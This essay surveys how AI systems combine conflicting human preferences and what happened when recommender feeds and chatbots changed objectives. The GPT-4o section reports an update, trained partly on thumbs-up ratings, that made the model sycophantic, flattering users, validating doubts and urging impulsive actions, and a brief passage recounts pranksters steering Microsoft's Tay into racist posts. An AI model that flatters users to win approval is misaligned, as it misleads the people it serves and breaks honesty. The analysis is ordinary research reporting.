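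In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much utility a method can lose when people choose in this way. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1. If the 60 users value A at 0.2, the 40 value B at 1, and everyone values the other answer at 0, then the average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B, so picking A gives a ratio of 3.3.

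The bounds are multiples or powers of one quantity:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, D is about β/2. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, the value at which raters comparing the best and worst possible answers pick the worst 1% of the time.

| Method | Worst-case distortion | With β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method that gets one comparison per person | at least D | at least 2.34 |
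| Nash learning, with or without a limit on distance from the starting model | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF with no such limit | more than D, at most D² | between 2.34 and 5.5 |
| RLHF with a limit | can grow exponentially with β, or without bound for some ways of pairing answers | no general guarantee |

Even the best method may therefore give users only 43% of the utility they could have had. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With a β of 4.6, the small group's strong preference balances the large group's weak one, so every pair of answers splits the raters evenly. The special answer is worth 2.34 times as much on average as any other, but the comparisons can't be used to identify it.

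*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mixture of answers that, on average, raters prefer to any other mixture at least half the time. It does this without giving each answer a single score. With Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, the mixture gives A three times in 11, B seven times and C once. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't do better in every case. In the table with three answers, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so Nash learning always gives A. The Borda count picks B, which has a higher total utility than A.

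The rule for RLHF performs worst when raters mostly compare answers that the finished chatbot will rarely give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly it can perform when the starting model writes the answers being compared.

Asking each rater for slightly more information may help more than changing the formula. If raters split evenly between two answers, one comparison per person can't show whether the population hardly cares or strongly disagrees. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. A designer could then maximize whatever measure of welfare people had agreed on, including one that gives priority to the worst off.

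### Why people might misstate what they want

In a CIRL game, the person has no reason to mislead the assistant, because the two share a reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. The assistant maximizes the sum of their rewards, while each person cares only about her own.

Suppose two people each show a robot gardener how to spend a ten-hour day, and it copies the average. One shows two hours on flowers, and the other wants six. If the second person shows six, the robot will spend four, but he can get the six he wants by exaggerating and showing ten. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proves that people can efficiently calculate how to exaggerate in this way against a common form of inverse reinforcement learning.

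Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. In a system that doesn't choose by lottery, if each person always has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do, then either one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers a lottery that picks a person at random and follows her preferences.

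Honest reports are easier to get when the options lie on a scale. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters think an answer deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, and the first rater can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by lying.

Fickinger and colleagues study what happens when people have to act on the preferences they report. Suppose three coworkers have a robot that brings everyone the same lunch, chosen by vote with ties broken at random. One of them values pizza at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. If the others vote for curry and salad, her honest vote creates a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for curry gets her 0.4. But if she has to vote by eating her choice the day before, she loses 0.1 by eating curry instead of pizza and gains only 0.07 from the vote, so she is better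 off being honest. With three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to lie, and this requirement reduces that to a ninth.

More demonstrations strengthen the effect. If she has to eat more than 50 lunches before the robot brings one, she can't gain by lying on more than 10% of those days, because she would lose over 0.5 by lying and the robot's single lunch is worth at most 0.5. But if the robot then brings lunch for years, she could gain far more by lying than she would lose.

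Rating a chatbot's answers requires no such sacrifice, and neither did talking to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and pranksters got it to post racist remarks within a day.

Demonstrations that require some sacrifice solve only part of the problem. Someone who acts on her preferences shows which option she likes best, but not by how much. Even if the 60 users who slightly prefer A and the 40 who strongly prefer B are all honest, the assistant might still choose A. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches for a while and then settles on one action can keep losing utility in every later round when it serves several perfectly rational people, though it loses none when it serves one.

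### Asking the public

Conitzer and colleagues, who include Russell, want companies to openly choose the rule for combining feedback. A panel could rank each set of answers, and a voting rule could combine the rankings before anyone trains a reward model. Alternatively, a company could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative population. That could correct for the shortage of low-income students among the college chatbot's customers, if the predictions were accurate.

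Written principles also need a rule for combining the views of people who disagree. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The organizers looked for statements with support across the groups. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic was using, and the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

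The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on tests covering nine social categories and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models.

Requiring support across groups protects minorities but leaves the hardest disagreements unresolved. Participants split over whether the AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the public's constitution included neither position. The trained model still had to answer questions where the two values conflict.

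OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge answers to contentious prompts, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. In both projects, the public influenced the text, but the company decided what to ask, which suggestions to adopt and how to train on the result.

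### One system or several

The chatbot can give different answers to users who disagree about A and B. If it gives A to the 60 who prefer A and B to the 40 who prefer B, the total gain is 260 units, compared with 200 if everyone gets B. Nobody has to decide how one person's units compare with another's, because everyone gets the answer they prefer.

Chatbots with user accounts often have enough information about their users to answer different groups differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this information to learn different mixtures of answers for these groups. A person may belong to several groups but still gets one mixture. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee D, measured against the best single mixture for that group, and the method needs only one comparison per person. In a test on people's ratings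 of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning with the same mixture for everyone.

Companies can also keep several reward models without guessing which one suits a user. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could present several answers, combine them into a statement that most people accept, or vary which reward model it follows. They also report concerns that tailoring answers to each person could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

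The case for a shared objective is strongest when the answer a model gives one person affects others. A personal model may satisfy a user who wants help harassing a neighbour, but the neighbour has no say in how it responds. Some decisions also can't vary from person to person. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the US federal government may want to adopt a single system that affects all its citizens. They add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

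Personalization therefore works best for matters such as tone, level of detail or coffee, where a user's choice barely affects anyone else. It is less clearly suited to many political and medical questions, because a chatbot's answer can change how someone votes or whether she vaccinates her children, which affects other people. People disagree about which of these answers should vary between users, and companies can't settle that disagreement by giving each user a different rule.

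## What happened when live systems were given different objectives

Companies that run feeds and chatbots often change what their systems optimize, and outside researchers have found ways to do this without the companies' help. A company's account of a change it made for everyone at once is the weakest evidence, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Audits compare two feeds for the same person at one moment. Experiments that randomly assign people to feeds and question them days or months later give the best evidence that a feed caused a difference.

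### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube's early recommender, like others, rewarded clickbait. In 2012 the company switched from clicks to *watch time*, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, wrote in a 2021 company post that views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value.

People may also watch for a long time because a video is hard to turn off, as in the model of impulsive and considered choices. YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. A model trained on the answers predicts ratings for everyone else. In an invented example, people watch a rant for 30 minutes on average and a repair tutorial for 10, and 20% would give the rant at least four stars, against 90%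 for the tutorial. The tutorial then has more valued watch time than the rant, an average of 9 minutes against 6, despite its lower total watch time.

Satisfaction was still not enough, since someone who believes a false medical claim may give the video five stars. In 2019 YouTube added a separate rule to recommend such "borderline" videos less. It reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

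Studies have found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. This is evidence against the earlier criticism that the watch-time objective led viewers step by step to political extremes. YouTube's figures show that it can steer viewing away from a type of video, but not how much harm the old objective did or whether viewers are better off under the new one.

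### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would move from relevant content to "meaningful social interactions", and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked company documents, the points used to rank posts under this goal. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, adjusted for how close the people were to each other.

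People write long comments when catching up with a friend, but also when they are furious. Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that the new weights were rewarding outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Some European political parties told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those now did better. A Facebook spokesperson replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. The change reached everyone, so the documents aren't enough to separate its effect on politics from other causes. They do show publishers and parties adapting to the objective, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

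Facebook made a narrower, more informative change in September 2020, when it cut the value of an angry-face reaction from several likes to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before, according to documents the Washington Post reported on in 2021.

Changing one weight therefore worked better here than in Li and Gao's simulation of X. Facebook took three years to make the change after first giving the reaction extra points.

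### User approval in a chatbot's objective

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed at pleasing users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

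OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To see how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and gets a thumbs-up from 90%.

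| Weight on thumbs-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall than the honest one once the weight passes two-thirds. Reinforcement learning then makes the flattering answer much more common, even though the honest one still scores higher on the original signal.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but it did well in *A/B tests*, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company decided to launch because of those results. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers at the time.

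The effect of the thumbs-up signal can't be isolated, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought that several changes might have combined to cause the problem. The company could fix it within days because the flattery was obvious and users complained. A model that agreed with people slightly too often might have stayed in use for much longer.

### Ranked feeds and what users say they want

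In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking. They used a browser extension and Twitter's data service to collect the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. The 806 participants then judged these tweets in mixed order. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

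| What participants judged | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader's view of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If anger scores follow a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, the ranking raised engagement by showing people tweets they said they wanted less. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

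One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of roughly 20. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing people more tweets from their own side. With only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, the simulation could not offer readers many civil posts by their opponents.

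A later audit suggests that the conflict between engagement and stated values arises in the ranking of posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined feeds from autumn 2024. The values in posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ranking favoured values that correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04.

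Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain this result. People's likes and reposts matched their stated values, but Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs, perhaps because they were replying to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions recorded, yet X's formula had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If every other reaction counted as one like, replies at that weight would contribute two-thirds of all the points. The data on reactions came from only 149 people over one day, so this explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

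Both audits covered a single moment. Over time, a ranking also affects which accounts people follow and what authors write, so some of its influence is already in the chronological feed.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Audits can't show whether a feed changes anyone's opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that result.

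In summer 2023, researchers paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Turning off the ranking for people who already used it had no significant effect on their political views. When people who had used the chronological feed were given the ranked one, their engagement increased and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

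The difference may come from the accounts people follow. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People kept following such accounts after the ranking was off. If these follows explain the difference, restoring an old objective does not undo the new one's effects. However, only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose to avoid the ranking may react to it differently from others.

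Neither switch changed *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. A chronological feed removes the engagement objective without replacing it with any particular value, so it is a weak test of what a better objective could do.

### Moving hostile posts down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a specific value on X without the company's cooperation. When a participant opened the site, a browser extension sent the feed to a language model and rearranged it within seconds. The model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

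The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer before the 2024 US election. The feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, while others saw extra ones. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Participants, with controls | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
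|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. The intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated. Still, the two experiments moved attitudes in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if hostile posts had no effect. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

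These results all rely on self-reported feelings. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. A week is too short to tell whether the change would last, and the study excluded people whose feeds contained little politics.

### Five rankings for six months

The largest test so far began as a competition. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election. The table shows each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

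| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which people or groups take positions more typical of the other party | Not significant |
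| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of polarization to the 49th. Stray and colleagues also express the result as a fall of 1.5 points in the thermometer gap between the parties, or two and a half years of the long-term increase in American polarization. This is also correct, but it makes a very small change sound large. Part of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

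The researchers listed ten main outcomes in advance. Polarization fell, but well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not significantly change. If each outcome is tested separately at the usual 5% threshold, about every second study with ten outcomes would produce a false positive. The polarization result would therefore be weak evidence alone, but it is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect. However, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that short surveys inside the feeds showed no effect in the six-month study.

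The study also shows how hard it is to turn a value into a measurement. Add News, which the researchers designed to teach people about current events, reduced polarization but had no significant effect on what people knew. The researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to comment length, so a company optimizing for its score would have rewarded long comments.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair, but the results may not hold for people who would never install such software.

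### What a better feed costs

Platforms have a commercial reason to reject any ranking that reduces the time users spend on them. In the six-month experiment, the new rankings together reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and did not significantly change it on Facebook or Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that at least some platforms could do some social good without giving up profit.

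Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is less encouraging. Their 2024 preprint found no significant effect on engagement. But in the version *Science* published, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to ScienceBlog and The Decoder. They reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw, though.

Users in the six-month study also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average and 0.068 with Add News. Political news can be unpleasant, and the inserted stories may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. Add News was one of the two rankings that most reduced polarization, but a company that optimized for satisfaction would have a reason to reject it. User satisfaction and social goals don't always conflict. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study in which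 more varied feeds cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, partly because their extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Users who become less polarized may also share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists may write more constructively if that gets them readers. These predictions are plausible, but Facebook's experience suggests that authors can also learn to satisfy a formula while defeating its purpose. An experiment on a few thousand scattered users can't test how authors would respond, because nobody writes posts to suit its rankings.

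### Who chose the new value

Users did not choose any of these values. YouTube's and Facebook's managers decided what to reward. In the six-month study, expert judges, including Hadfield-Menell, selected three of the rankings from a competition announced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), and the researchers picked the other two. Google's Jigsaw unit, which had built the classifiers for those two, helped pay for testing them.

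Participants consented to the experiment, but a company that reduced polarization for everyone would be changing users' political feelings without asking them. Some people think their hostility to the other party is justified. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, since X's feed changed some users' political views without their consent.

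A consultation that covers several sectors can still underrepresent most countries. Stray and his co-authors gathered views for their 2023 list of values for recommender systems at a workshop of people from companies, universities and civil society. Almost all participants were based in the United States, so the team added ideas from other traditions, including African philosophy.

Users could also choose how their feeds are ranked. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents Piccardi's software as a step towards user-controlled feeds, and members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building feeds that users of the social network Bluesky will be able to choose. But people who most dislike the other party may be the least likely to choose a ranking that softens their views. Milli and colleagues' simulation also suggests that following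 users' wishes would not remove attacks on the other side.

OpenAI faced a similar choice after withdrawing its update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users with different cultures and tastes. Letting each user adjust the personality would help someone who finds ChatGPT too cheerful, but it would also let someone who likes being agreed with ask for the behaviour OpenAI had just removed.
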